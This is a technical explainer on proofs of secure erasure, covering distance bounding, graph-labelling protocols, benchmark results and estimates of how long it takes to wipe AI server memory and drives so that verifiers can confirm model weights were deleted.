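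Distance bounding allows the device to communicate but makes outside help arrive too late. Brands and Chaum introduced the method in the 1990s to stop relay attacks, in which an attacker passes messages between two distant devices. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists contactless payment cards, wireless car keys and building access systems among the targets. A thief with a relay can make a car respond to a key still in the owner's house. Encryption does not prevent this, because the relayed messages are genuine.

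The verifier sends a challenge and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the machine that replied can be no farther away than

*d* = speed of light × (*t* − *t*ₚ)/2,

where *t*ₚ is the time it took to work out the reply. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) points out that this detects delay rather than relaying itself. A slow network could therefore make an honest device fail, and the parties would need to agree in advance on how to handle late replies.

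The time limit determines how close a helper must be. Light can travel 150 metres and back in one microsecond, and 150 kilometres and back in one millisecond, far enough to reach another city. Time allowed for processing also helps the cheater. If an honest device needs 10 microseconds to find a block and a helper can do it almost instantly, the helper can be about 1.5 kilometres farther away.

For this reason, designers of distance-bounding protocols have usually kept messages to a single bit and the device's calculations very simple. A 4,096-bit reply is much longer. It takes only about 10 nanoseconds to send on a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which adds about 1.5 metres to the possible distance, but it would take much longer over a sensor's radio. Bursuc and colleagues note that some contactless payment protocols already time 32-bit messages.

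The verifier must also measure the time itself. Trujillo-Rasua examined a variant of SPEED, an erasure protocol in which the device times the verifier's replies. This protects an honest device from erasure commands sent by a distant stranger. But a dishonest device can give its secret key to an accomplice elsewhere, who completes the protocol while the device keeps its data.

### A local device and a distant partner

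To prove their protocol secure without isolation, Bursuc and colleagues split the cheater in two. The local device is the one the verifier wants erased, and it has only *M* bits available for answering requests. Its distant partner has unlimited memory and computing power. They play against the verifier in the following experiment:

1. The verifier chooses a random filler, and the distant partner sees all of it.
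2. Before each request, the partner writes any *M* bits it likes into the local device, using everything it has learned from earlier requests.
3. The verifier requests a random block, and the local device has to answer without any further help.
4. The cheater wins if all *r* answers are correct.

The experiment models the time limit by forbidding the partner to act between a request and its answer. The partner can store anything, including a complete copy of the weights. The bound in Corollary 1 still holds, because the counting argument already allows for a partner who sees the filler and rewrites the *M* bits between requests.

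Gil-Pons and colleagues compared nine erasure protocols, five of which are meant to work without isolation. Of those five, only the three from Bursuc and colleagues also have a formal proof and a formula for the cheater's chance of success. These three protocols don't use secret keys to identify the device, because a compromised device could leak them, so the verifier has to identify it another way, such as by looking at it.

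The accomplice must be far from the device, because Trujillo-Rasua showed in 2019 that no protocol can work if the two may be in the same place. In the proof, the device gives its keys to the accomplice, who then sends and receives every message in its place at exactly the same times. The verifier sees the same exchange, although the device has stored nothing. In a data centre with a time limit of one microsecond, the accomplice could be any server within 150 metres. The verifier would have to disconnect those servers or include them in the same erasure test.

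Trujillo-Rasua also proved that a protocol with a timed challenge can be secure if every accomplice is farther away than the time limit allows. The proof uses a symbolic model, which treats messages as abstract objects and assumes that the attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. A program called Tamarin checked a central part of the proof.

To make this abstract protocol practical, Trujillo-Rasua used a binary tree with a random bit stored at each node. In each challenge, the verifier tells the device to move left or right, and the device replies with the bit at the node it reaches. After the bottom level, it starts again from the top. A tree with 12 levels below the top has 8,191 nodes and takes up about 1 KB. Trujillo-Rasua calculated that a device that cheats by deleting one branch, freeing about a tenth of the memory, would pass 48 challenges with probability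 58%, but 768 challenges with probability about 2 in 10,000.

Bursuc and colleagues later pointed out a much better way to cheat. When the device moves left, it cannot reach the right half of the tree until it returns to the top, so it can delete that half until then. With help from a distant partner, the device needs only two bits of memory. Only two nodes can come next, so the partner can send the bits stored at those nodes before each challenge, and the device can answer every challenge correctly and on time. Trujillo-Rasua's proof missed this because the symbolic model represents whether the device has ever handled a message, but not how much it is storing at a given moment. In the random-block protocol, the next request could be for any of the *m* blocks, so the partner would have to send the whole filler in advance.

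## Computing the filler from a short seed

Sending 500 TB of random filler takes nearly three hours at 400 gigabits per second, but would take 46 days over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second. The verifier could instead send a seed, a random string of perhaps 256 bits, and have the device compute the filler from it.

But the counting argument no longer applies, because anyone can compress this filler to its seed. A cheater could store those 32 bytes, use the rest of the memory for something else, and recompute each block when the verifier asks for it. Dwork, Naor and Wee faced a similar paradox in *Pebbling and Proofs of Work* (2005), where they wanted a compact description of a large table that was supposed to be incompressible. They resolved it by building a trade-off between time and memory into the table. An erasure protocol can use the same idea if the verifier times the replies,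 because a cheater has to rebuild each block before the deadline, while an honest device only has to look it up.

Filler made by a simple recipe is too easy to rebuild. If block *i* is a hash of the seed and *i*, the device can recompute any block with a single hash. If each block is a hash of the previous one, a cheating device can store every tenth block, free 90% of the memory and still recompute any block with at most nine hashes. *Proofs of Space*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, considers a lookup table for reversing a function that shuffles *N* numbers, but rejects it because a known shortcut reverses such a function with only about √*N* steps and √*N* memory. For a table of two billion entries, that is about 46,000 of each.

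### Labelling a graph

The protocols that do work arrange the hashes in a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. The predecessors of a node *v* are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. A hash function *h* turns an input into a string of fixed length, here *w* bits. The security proofs treat *h* as a random oracle, an idealised function that gives a fresh random output for each new input, so nobody can predict an output without computing it. The seed determines which version of *h* the device uses.

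The device computes a label for each node by the rule

*l*(*v*) = *h*(*v*, *l*(*v*₁), …, *l*(*v*ₐ)),

where *v*₁ to *v*ₐ are the predecessors of *v*. A node without predecessors has the label *h*(*v*). The device therefore needs the labels of all the predecessors before it can compute the next one.

Suppose a device has room for three labels, in slots A, B and C, and has to label this graph of six nodes:

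| Node | Predecessors | Label | Where the device writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | *h*(1) | A |
| 2 | 1 | *h*(2, *l*(1)) | B |
| 3 | 2 | *h*(3, *l*(2)) | C |
| 4 | 1, 3 | *h*(4, *l*(1), *l*(3)) | A, over *l*(1) |
| 5 | 2, 4 | *h*(5, *l*(2), *l*(4)) | B, over *l*(2) |
| 6 | 3, 5 | *h*(6, *l*(3), *l*(5)) | C, over *l*(3) |

After six hashes, the memory contains the filler, which is *l*(4), *l*(5) and *l*(6). The verifier then asks for one of the three at random.

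A cheater who discards *l*(6) frees a third of the memory. If the verifier asks for it, the cheater has to recompute *l*(1), *l*(2), *l*(3) and then *l*(6), which takes four hashes. The cheater does better by storing *l*(3) and *l*(5) instead. It can return *l*(5) immediately, compute *l*(6) with one hash, and compute *l*(4) with two, by way of *l*(1). If the deadline leaves time for two hashes, this cheater always passes. If it leaves time for only one, the cheater fails whenever the verifier asks for *l*(4), and passes 20 requests with probability (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000.

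### The pebbling game

Researchers analyse this kind of cheating as a game played on the graph. A pebble on a node means the device has that node's label in memory. The player first places a limited number of pebbles on any nodes. An opponent then names a node, and the player must get a pebble onto it. Placing a new pebble corresponds to computing a hash, and is allowed only if all the node's predecessors have pebbles. The player may remove a pebble at any time. In the example, the cheater's best opening was to put pebbles on nodes 3 and 5.

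The pebbling game assumes that a device stores each label whole or not at all, so it leaves out some ways to cheat. In a simple counterexample from Dziembowski and colleagues, a device stores the XOR of two labels, which takes only as much space as one label. If the device recomputes either label, it can use the XOR to get the other without another hash. Dziembowski and colleagues had to assume that such tricks would not help a cheater much. *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model* (de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin, 2026) showed that this assumption can fail, by constructing proofs of space for which a cheater who XORs labels is much more efficient than any player of the pebbling game. A pebbling proof is therefore good evidence about a real device only if a further argument covers the bits in memory.

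### The protocols of 2011 and 2014

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, applied pebbling to proofs of erasure in a preprint of work published in 2011. They designed a function that is easy to describe but needs nearly all of a device's memory to compute. Kazana (2012), in *Security against space-restricted physical attacks*, sets out the protocol in three steps:

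1. The verifier sends a random input of *w* bits.
2. The device computes the function and returns the result, also *w* bits long.
3. The verifier accepts if the result is correct.

With 256-bit strings, the two sides exchange only 64 bytes, however large the memory is. Like Perito and Tsudik's protocol, this one relies on the isolation assumption.

Kazana also warns against relying too heavily on the random-oracle model. In that model, a device could prove erasure by returning one hash of a long random string that fills its memory, because it would need the whole string before it could query the oracle. Many real hash functions read their input piece by piece, so they have the same weakness as the checksum that Perito and Tsudik rejected. The graph protocols avoid this problem by applying the hash only to short inputs.

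The 2011 protocol is slow because the number of hashes that the device and the verifier must each compute grows with the square of the memory size. A memory of 64 GiB (about 69 GB) holds 2³¹ blocks of 256 bits. Ignoring constant factors, each party would have to compute about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ hashes, the square of 2³¹. At a billion hashes per second, this would take nearly 150 years.

*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) reduced the work so that it grows only slightly faster than the memory size, in exchange for what the paper calls slightly more relaxed guarantees. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the proof for the paper's graph protocol guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which is less than 16 TB in a 500 TB system. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the device still holds the 2 TB example model, or even 200 copies of it. The device also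 computes labels after receiving the verifier's request, so the verifier can't set a tight deadline.

Karvelas and Kiayias proposed another protocol that uses hard-to-invert hash functions instead of a graph. Its proof assumes that the cheater cannot compute hashes while answering the verifier. Gil-Pons and colleagues know of no way to enforce this restriction.

### Many long chains

In 2024, Bursuc and colleagues combined a seed with timed requests for single blocks. The device labels the nodes of an agreed graph and fills its memory with the labels of *m* chosen nodes. The verifier then requests random blocks, as in the random-fill protocol, and the security proof allows for the same kind of distant partner.

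This works only if a cheater who stores too few labels faces a long recomputation for many of the possible requests. Earlier protocols needed only one long path to remain in the graph. Here the verifier asks for one block at a time, so if only one block were slow to recompute, the verifier would rarely ask for it.

Bursuc and colleagues therefore require a stronger form of depth-robustness. The graph is (*m*, *γ*)-depth-robust if deleting any *s* nodes, where *s* is less than *m*, leaves at least *m* − *s* of the *m* chosen nodes at the end of a path of *γ* or more nodes. The deleted nodes represent labels that the cheater already has. To rebuild the label at the end of such a path, the device has to compute at least *γ* hashes in order. Extra processors can't shorten this sequence, because each hash needs the result of the previous one.

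The verifier has to set the deadline so that

*q* < *γ*,

where *q* is the number of hashes that the device can compute before the deadline, and *γ* is the fewest that it needs to rebuild a missing label. The six-node graph has *γ* = 2, since storing *l*(3) and *l*(5) leaves at most two hashes to compute. It is therefore secure only if the device has time for no more than one.

As a more realistic example, suppose the deadline is one microsecond, a hash takes 50 nanoseconds and the device can compute 50 hashes in parallel. Then *q* is 1,000. A chain of more than 20 hashes would miss the deadline, but the theorem counts every hash, including those computed in parallel, so the verifier needs a *γ* above 1,000 to rely on it.

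### The security theorem

If *q* < *γ*, Bursuc and colleagues prove that a cheater with *M* bits of memory available for answering passes *r* requests with probability at most

(*M*′/*m*)^*r* + 2^(−*w*₀).

The values of *M*′ and *w*₀ depend on what the proof assumes about the cheater. For a "graph-restricted" cheater, *w*₀ = *w* and *M*′ = *M*/*w*, rounded up. This cheater may freely compress, cut up or XOR labels, but it never guesses, meaning it hashes only correct inputs and gives only correct answers. For an arbitrary cheater, *w*₀ = *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q* and *M*′ = *M*/*w*₀, rounded up.

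In the proof, the cheating device hypothetically runs on all *m* possible requests in parallel. Every label that the device uses before computing is marked, because such a label must have come from the *M* bits in memory. The outputs of a random oracle can't be compressed, so *M* bits can almost never supply more than about *M*/*w* labels. By depth-robustness, each of the remaining blocks lies at the end of a chain of at least *γ* hashes, which the device can't finish in time. The chance of answering a random request is therefore at most *M*′/*m*. The argument limits the information in memory directly, so it does not assume the device stores whole labels.

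If a graph-restricted cheater hides 6 KB in a 100 KB device, the verifier needs 112 requests to reduce the cheater's chance of passing to one in a thousand. The bound is nearly exact, because a cheater can come close to it by storing as many of the *m* labels as fit.

The result for arbitrary cheaters is much weaker for large memories. The proof has to record where in the computation each marked label appeared, which takes log₂ *m* + log₂ *q* bits per label. For a 500 TB system with 256-bit blocks and *q* = 1,000, that is about 54 bits out of 256. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against a cheater who hides up to about a fifth of the memory, and the example model takes up only 0.4%.

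Larger blocks reduce this penalty. With blocks of 4,096 bits, which were large enough in the random-fill protocol, the penalty is still about 1.2%. With blocks of 65,536 bits, or 8 KB, it falls to 0.07%. About 4,200 requests are then enough to reduce a cheater's chance of passing to one in a million, compared with about 3,450 for a graph-restricted cheater. However, blocks this large would require the hash function to produce much longer outputs, and each reply would take longer to send. No known attack accounts for the penalty, and Bursuc and colleagues leave closing the gap between the two bounds to future work.

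### Filling memory without spare room

A device that needs a lot of extra memory to compute the filler can't fill itself completely. The graph must therefore allow in-place labelling, which needs only enough memory for the final *m* labels plus a small, fixed amount of working space. The six-node graph has this property, because each new label can overwrite one that is no longer needed.

Bursuc and colleagues found no existing graph with both this property and the depth-robustness they needed, so they built a family of such graphs recursively. Each graph consists of two copies of the next smaller one, joined by connectors. A connector can link any set of its inputs to an equal number of outputs, in any pairing, by paths that share no nodes. A cheater therefore cuts off no more routes by storing labels from inside a connector than by storing the same number of labels from its inputs and outputs.

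The connectors are made of butterfly graphs, in which two labels in one layer determine two in the next, so the device can compute the new pair and overwrite the old one. It labels the left copy, then the connectors, then the right copy, whose labels remain in memory as the filler.

For *m* = 2^*k* blocks, the device computes (*k*² + *k* + 3) × 2^(*k*+1) − 2 hashes, and *γ* is at least *m*. With 64 GiB of memory and 256-bit blocks, *m* is about two billion, and the device computes about 4.3 trillion hashes, or roughly 2,000 per block. A *γ* of two billion is far more than a microsecond deadline requires, so Bursuc and colleagues offer a lighter version that divides the memory into groups of 16 blocks and gives each group its own small graph. This reduces *γ* to 16 and the work to about 46 hashes per block.

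Their formula also gives the cost of groups of other sizes. The following table assumes 50 nanoseconds per hash and a total of a billion hashes per second:

| Blocks per group, also *γ* | Hashes per block | Shortest time to rebuild a missing label | Time to fill 64 GiB, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46 | 0.8 microseconds | 1.6 minutes |
| 1,024 | 226 | 51 microseconds | 8 minutes |
| 32,768 | 486 | 1.6 milliseconds | 17 minutes |
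| 2³¹ (whole memory) | 1,990 | 107 seconds | 71 minutes |

With a deadline of one microsecond, groups of 16 are too small, because a cheater could rebuild a label in 0.8 microseconds. Groups of 1,024 satisfy the theorem at *q* = 1,000.

Small groups also save work for the verifier, which needs the correct answers to check the responses. It would have to repeat the whole computation for one large graph, but with separate groups it only has to label those containing the blocks it plans to request. Labeling a group of 1,024 takes about 231,000 hashes.

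### Proofs of space

Graph labelling is also the basis of proofs of space, which show that someone has set aside a certain amount of storage. Dziembowski and colleagues give the example of a free email service that requires 100 GB of disk space for each address, to make it expensive for spammers to register thousands. Pietrzak (2018) describes proofs of space as an alternative to the energy-intensive computations that secure Bitcoin.

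A user with a 2 TB disk can set aside 100 GB to get an email address without deleting anything, as long as that much is free. The proof shows that some space is in use for the protocol but not what is stored in the rest, whereas a proof of erasure has to account for the whole memory.

Dziembowski and colleagues note that a proof of space implies a proof of erasure if answering requires a large amount of memory and a cheater can't substitute extra computing time for memory. But the guarantee can be very weak. According to Bursuc and colleagues, existing constructions need memory proportional to *m* log *m* to prove the storage of *m* blocks. Ignoring constant factors, proving the storage of 2³¹ blocks would take about 31 times that much memory, so the proof would cover only about 3% of the device. This hardly matters to an email service, but a prover could hide a model in the other 97%. The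 usual security definitions also rely on the isolation assumption.

More fundamentally, using memory does not necessarily erase it. Dziembowski and colleagues cite a result showing that a computation can use memory already full of random data and restore that data at the end. A device might therefore be able to show that it has access to some memory without permanently losing its contents.

### Tests on three microcontrollers

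Gil-Pons and colleagues were the first to compare erasure protocols on the same hardware. They ran seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers with clock speeds of 16 to 48 MHz. The verifier was a laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth. Five of the protocols generate filler with hashes, and the researchers tested these with up to six hash implementations. Besides the protocols already described, they included one by Karame and Li (2015), designed as a more efficient version of Perito and Tsudik's.

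The table gives the total time with the fastest hash for each device. The three protocols from 2024 used 71 requests, enough to show that 90% of the memory was erased, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheater would pass.

| Protocol | Works without isolation | Share erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
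| Karame and Li | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | No | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | No | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | Yes | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, light graph | Yes | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

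No protocol was best in every setting. The protocols that send the filler were quick on the two slower chips, which used a simple Bluetooth module, but slow on the CC2652, where every message had to pass through a more elaborate version of Bluetooth. The quadratic protocol from 2011 did well because the memories were tiny, with 8 KB holding only 256 blocks of 256 bits. The light graph was the only protocol that did not do poorly on any criterion, including whether it had a formal proof.

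The choice of hash function sometimes affected the running time more than the choice of protocol did. On the FR5994, filling 2 KB with the full graph took 219 seconds with Ascon, which NIST selected for small devices. It took 8.6 seconds with a function that used the chip's built-in encryption hardware, although nobody has thoroughly studied that function's security. The hash program also takes up memory that the protocol can't erase. BLAKE3, one of the faster functions, needed more than 20 KB on each chip, several times the amount being erased.

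Gil-Pons and colleagues measured performance and did not test attacks, but their times give a rough idea of whether *q* < *γ* would hold. On the CC2652, labeling the light graph required 11,744 hashes and took about 0.6 seconds, or about 50 microseconds per hash. The 71 requests took the other 6.6 seconds, or 93 milliseconds each, and the deadline would have to be at least that long for an honest device to pass. A cheater with a faster way to exchange messages could use most of that time to compute about 1,800 hashes, far more than the *γ* of 16 for the light graph or 256 for the full one. It could also rebuild a whole group of 16 blocks from the seed, which takes 734 hashes, or about 37 milliseconds. To prevent this, a verifier would need a much faster link or much longer chains.

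For large memories and high security, Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend the light graph if communication is slow and random fill if it is fast. They extrapolated this from tests on a few kilobytes, but a simple calculation supports it for larger machines. A 400-gigabit link can deliver 64 GiB of random data in about 1.4 seconds, while computing it in groups of 1,024 blocks would take eight minutes at a billion hashes per second. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the data would take about nine minutes, roughly as long as computing it.

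## Wiping the memory of AI servers

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory each. A server for large AI models has billions of times as much, spread over several kinds of chips and drives. In 2026, Amodo Design ran experiments to estimate how long it would take to fill all of this memory with known data. The wipe times in the first version did not account for part of the security requirement, so samdorey gives corrected results.

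### Where a server keeps data

Amodo used Nvidia's GB200 as its example of a large system. A full GB200 rack has 18 compute trays, each of which is a server with four graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the AI calculations. Data in a tray can be in any of these places:

| Place | Approximate size per tray | Keeps data without power? |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and caches inside the processors | 1 GB | No |
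| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the GPUs | 0.75 TB | No |
| Main memory, used by the CPUs | 1 TB | No |
| Solid-state drives | 15 TB | Yes |
| Network cards and management chips | Varies | Partly |

The example model at 16 bits is slightly too large for a tray's HBM and main memory combined, but the 4-bit version fits in the HBM alone. The drives could hold seven copies of the 16-bit file.

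HBM and main memory lose their contents within seconds or minutes of a power cut. If a machine is being retired, inspectors could watch the prover unplug it. A proof of erasure is more useful for machines that stay in service, because the verifier can check it over a network connection without having to watch every power supply or look for hidden batteries.

### Getting past the operating system

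An ordinary program cannot control which physical memory it writes to. The operating system gives it virtual addresses, and a part of the processor called the memory management unit translates these into physical locations. When memory runs short, the operating system moves some of the contents to a drive. If a program is written to fill all of the memory, some of its filler may therefore go to the drive, and the operating system may shut the program down for using too much memory.

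Linux offers direct access to physical memory through the file /dev/mem, but most standard versions disable it because malware could abuse it. Even with this access, the operating system can interrupt the program or reclaim its memory. Amodo therefore built the erasing program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the program can prevent its memory from being moved to the drive. The machine can crash if the program takes memory that the kernel needs.

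Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with 2 GB of main memory and an attached solid-state drive. The engineers removed as much of the operating system as they could, including the display drivers, and loaded the rest over the network. The Pi then computed its filler from a seed, using the graph method from Bursuc and colleagues. The verifier's program used the same graph code, so it could compute the correct answers independently.

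A simple version of the program filled more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and the whole drive, but it was slow. Deciding which memory was safe to overwrite was the most complex part, and mistakes crashed the program or the whole machine. The engineers then made the program faster by using several processor cores and computing several hashes with one instruction. They also saved memory by storing each hash's inputs where its result would go, so the result overwrote them.

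### Filling 130 GiB of memory

Amodo ran the larger tests on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. The filler consisted of 32-byte labels, so the speed of the wipe depended on how fast the hardware could hash short inputs. Amodo compared several hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes. BLAKE3 was the only practical choice on the GPU. On the CPU, Dual-AES-PRF was faster, because modern processors have special instructions for the AES encryption it uses.

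Amodo therefore used BLAKE3 to fill the HBM and Dual-AES-PRF to fill main memory and the drives. samdorey adds that this makes it harder to cheat by having the GPU recompute missing labels for main memory, or having the CPU recompute them for the HBM.

According to samdorey, the hash function does not have to be cryptographically strong as long as it behaves like a random oracle. That is a demanding condition. Functions like Dual-AES-PRF are meant to be unpredictable to someone without the key, but a cheating prover needs the key to compute the labels. Cryptographers would have to check that knowing the key gives the prover no shortcut.

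With a single graph, 130 GiB of memory holds about 4.4 billion labels. The device also has to compute many intermediate labels that it later overwrites, which brings the total to 9.1 trillion hashes, or nearly 2,100 for each label it keeps. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second, this takes

9.1 × 10¹² / (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or about 61 hours.

To save time, Amodo divided the memory into chunks and gave each its own smaller graph. The chunks must still be large enough that a cheater cannot rebuild a missing label before the deadline (the condition *q* < *γ*). Amodo assumed a deadline of 1 millisecond, in which the device can compute 40,900 hashes at the measured rate. The graphs come in powers of two, so Amodo chose a *γ* of 65,536 for main memory, which makes each chunk 2 MiB. For the GPU, it used a *γ* of 32,768. Amodo then scaled the results up to the memory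 of a GB200 tray, excluding the drives, and got 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes.

Smaller graphs account for only part of this improvement. The formula from Bursuc and colleagues gives 550 hashes per label for a chunk of 65,536 labels, which would reduce the 61 hours to about 16. The rest presumably comes from working on many chunks at once, since Amodo ran 32 threads on the CPU.

If 40.9 million hashes per second is the speed of one thread, then 32 threads can compute 1.3 million hashes in a millisecond. The security theorem counts all of these, so it would not apply with a *γ* of 65,536. In practice, a cheater would still have trouble, because a path of 65,536 hashes would take 1.6 milliseconds. To satisfy the theorem as well, the verifier could require larger chunks or set a shorter deadline:

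| Deadline | Threads counted | Hashes before the deadline | *γ* | Hashes per label | Time to fill 130 GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1 | 40,900 | 65,536 | 550 | 31 minutes |
| 1 ms | 32 | 1.3 million | 2.1 million | 930 | 52 minutes |
| 10 µs | 32 | 13,100 | 16,384 | 426 | 24 minutes |

These times assume that all 32 threads run at the full measured rate. A shorter deadline may be realistic, because samdorey describes 1 millisecond as a safe overestimate. Reading the memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, and the switches in a modern data centre add only microseconds.

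With 32-byte labels, the theorem's gap for arbitrary cheaters is again almost a fifth of the memory. Amodo would have to measure how larger labels affect speed.

The 3,450 requests take about 3.5 seconds in total, at 1 millisecond each. To know the correct answer to one request, the verifier has to compute a whole chunk, which takes 36 million hashes, or about 0.9 seconds on one thread. The verifier can do this in advance or while the prover's machine is still filling its memory.

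Sending random data would avoid the hashing. A single 400-gigabit link would need 2.8 hours for a whole rack, but if each tray had its own link, the verifier could fill a tray's HBM and main memory in about 35 seconds. Amodo chose to compute the filler partly so the network would not limit the speed, and partly so the verifier would not have to store a copy of everything. The second reason is weaker, because the verifier only has to keep the blocks it plans to request. But the verifier would need equipment that can generate random data and send it to every tray at full speed.

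### Slow drives

Manufacturers usually advertise the speed of a drive's fast cache, which holds about 30 GB on most 1 TB drives. Once the cache is full, writing becomes much slower. Amodo tested a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. At that speed, the drive would fill in about four minutes. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped and then fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling the whole drive took about 95 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second.

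At that speed, wiping the 15 TB in a GB200 tray would take almost 25 hours. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from a single drive. samdorey expects newer drives to sustain higher speeds and plans to test writing to several at once. Four drives working in parallel would finish in a little over six hours. But 18 trays with 15 TB each have only 270 TB of drives, well short of the 500 TB given for a rack. If the other 230 TB is also on drives, the wipe would take longer.

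Faster drives might not be enough if the server also has to compute the filler. With chunks of 65,536 labels, 15 TB requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ hashes. Even at 1.3 billion hashes per second, the most that 32 threads could manage at the rate above, this would take 55 hours. samdorey suggests computing the hashes on the GPUs if hashing becomes the bottleneck. Sending the filler to the server may be better for drives, since a 400-gigabit link can deliver 15 TB in five minutes, much faster than the drives can store it.

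Amodo is also considering data centres that keep their storage outside the compute trays. The trays could then go through the 43-minute wipe without waiting for drives to be wiped. The separate storage would need its own wipe, or inspectors could supervise its destruction if the prover no longer needed it.

### Wiping everything at once

A prover that wipes its drives one at a time can keep the weights by moving them to a drive that isn't being wiped. It can also move them between trays, where the verifier may not be able to see the traffic.

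To prevent this within a single server, Amodo fills all the memory and drives before the verifier makes its first request. The verifier then picks locations at random from the whole system. In a data centre, the procedure would have to cover every machine that can exchange data with the others before its answers are due. The slowest drive would therefore determine how long all of them stay out of service.

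The verifier could instead wipe the racks one after another, provided that each wiped rack stays disconnected until the last one has finished. The prover could then move the data only to racks that had not yet been wiped. This needs less equipment at any one time, but the first racks would be out of service for much longer.

Network switches also have memory, and samdorey lists wiping it as an unsolved problem. A data centre has separate switches for outside traffic, for traffic between GPUs and for management. Each switch has buffers that hold passing data, and usually a small computer with its own memory and storage. Some network cards also have their own processors and gigabytes of memory. The erasing program on the server can't reach any of these, so each device would need its own procedure, or inspectors would have to replace it.

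### The memory that remains

The erasing program cannot overwrite itself, the parts of the operating system it needs, or the drivers for the hardware. samdorey expects these to total less than 1 GiB, but that figure is a target, and Amodo still has to find out how small it can make a system that includes GPU drivers.

With 1 GiB per tray, no single tray could hide the example model. But a prover with many trays could hide a different piece in each and put the file back together after the wipe. For the model at 16 bits, it would need

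2 × 10¹² bytes / (1.07 × 10⁹ bytes per tray) ≈ 1,900 trays,

or slightly more than 100 racks. For the 4-bit version, 26 racks would be enough, and large AI data centres have far more than that. The real number would be higher, because the erasing software needs part of the space. Still, the verifier has to add up the unwiped memory of the whole data centre and cannot judge each tray separately.

The verifier could reduce this space by also requesting random parts of the operating system, whose contents it knows. The prover could still free some space by compressing the operating system. Another option is to cut the power to all the trays at once after the wipe, which would clear whatever remains in HBM and main memory.

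The drives have a much larger gap because of their spare flash. If the proportions are the same as Wei and colleagues found, the 15 TB of drives in one tray would have 0.9 to 3.75 TB of spare flash. Even 0.9 TB is enough to hold the example model at 4 bits. Cankaya lists this spare flash among the open questions that attackers hired to test the system should examine.

### Telling local memory from remote memory

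A tray could also pass the test with help from another server that stores the filler for it. samdorey writes that the deadline should be too short for the prover to fetch an answer from another device. The 1-millisecond deadline in Amodo's calculations is too long, because a tray could fetch data from another server hundreds of times within it.

Cankaya calculates how short the deadline would need to be. Reading a server's own main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. *PoSME* (2026), a proposal for proofs based on memory speed, gives a figure of 40 to 50 nanoseconds for current DDR5 memory and says HBM is only about 1.3 times faster for random reads. Reading another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, even over a fast network with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the other server's operating system.

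The verifier therefore has to detect an extra delay of 1 to 2 microseconds. If the server's software bypasses the slower parts of the operating system, Cankaya expects reply times to vary randomly by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. The extra delay would then be about ten times that variation. Copying data into local memory in advance would not help a cheater, because the requests are unpredictable and the filler takes up the whole memory.

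However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing probe, at any level of the network, told one server's main memory or HBM from another's. Researchers would first have to measure reply times from different positions, such as inside the server, at its network port and behind several switches. In most earlier experiments, the timing device was very close to the memory it tested, for example on a SIM card in a phone or in a protected part of the same computer's processor. A probe in every server would be expensive, but Cankaya thinks one probe per group of tightly connected GPUs would cost far less than the hardware it monitors.

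Response deadlines cannot rule out outside help when a verifier tests drives. Cankaya cites an average of about 3 microseconds for small reads from one of the fastest data-centre drives. Reading another server's main memory takes less time, so any deadline that an honest drive can meet also leaves time to fetch data from another server. To test drives, the verifier therefore still has to isolate the machines.

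A related experiment produced a much larger difference in timing. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) put 60 GB of random data in the HBM of an Nvidia H100 GPU. At random times, they had the GPU compute a hash that required reading this data in an unpredictable order. When they put the data in the server's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer because the GPU had to bring a lot of data over a slower connection.

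The test could also detect when the memory was being used for something else. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, the HBM could not hold both the model and the test data. Part of the test data moved to main memory, which caused a clearly visible delay. A prover could avoid this delay by keeping the test data in HBM, but the model would then run more slowly.

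This is useful for monitoring, but it does not prove erasure. The test data left about 20 GB of the GPU's 80 GB free. A second GPU could also store all the data, compute the hash and send back the short answer with almost no extra delay. Monfared and colleagues accept help from GPUs of the same model because they want to know whether the prover is using the right kind of hardware. They leave formal thresholds and error rates to future work. A verifier would need both before treating a late answer as evidence of cheating.

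### Wipes as part of routine monitoring

Cankaya proposes memory wipes as an optional part of a larger system for monitoring AI data centres under a treaty. The prover declares what its machines are doing, and network taps record fingerprints of the data that goes in and out. The verifier later has a random sample of the declared work repeated to check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains that if enough samples match, the prover would have had little time or computing power left for anything else. A server might still do some undeclared work and save the results for later, but a wipe would remove them.

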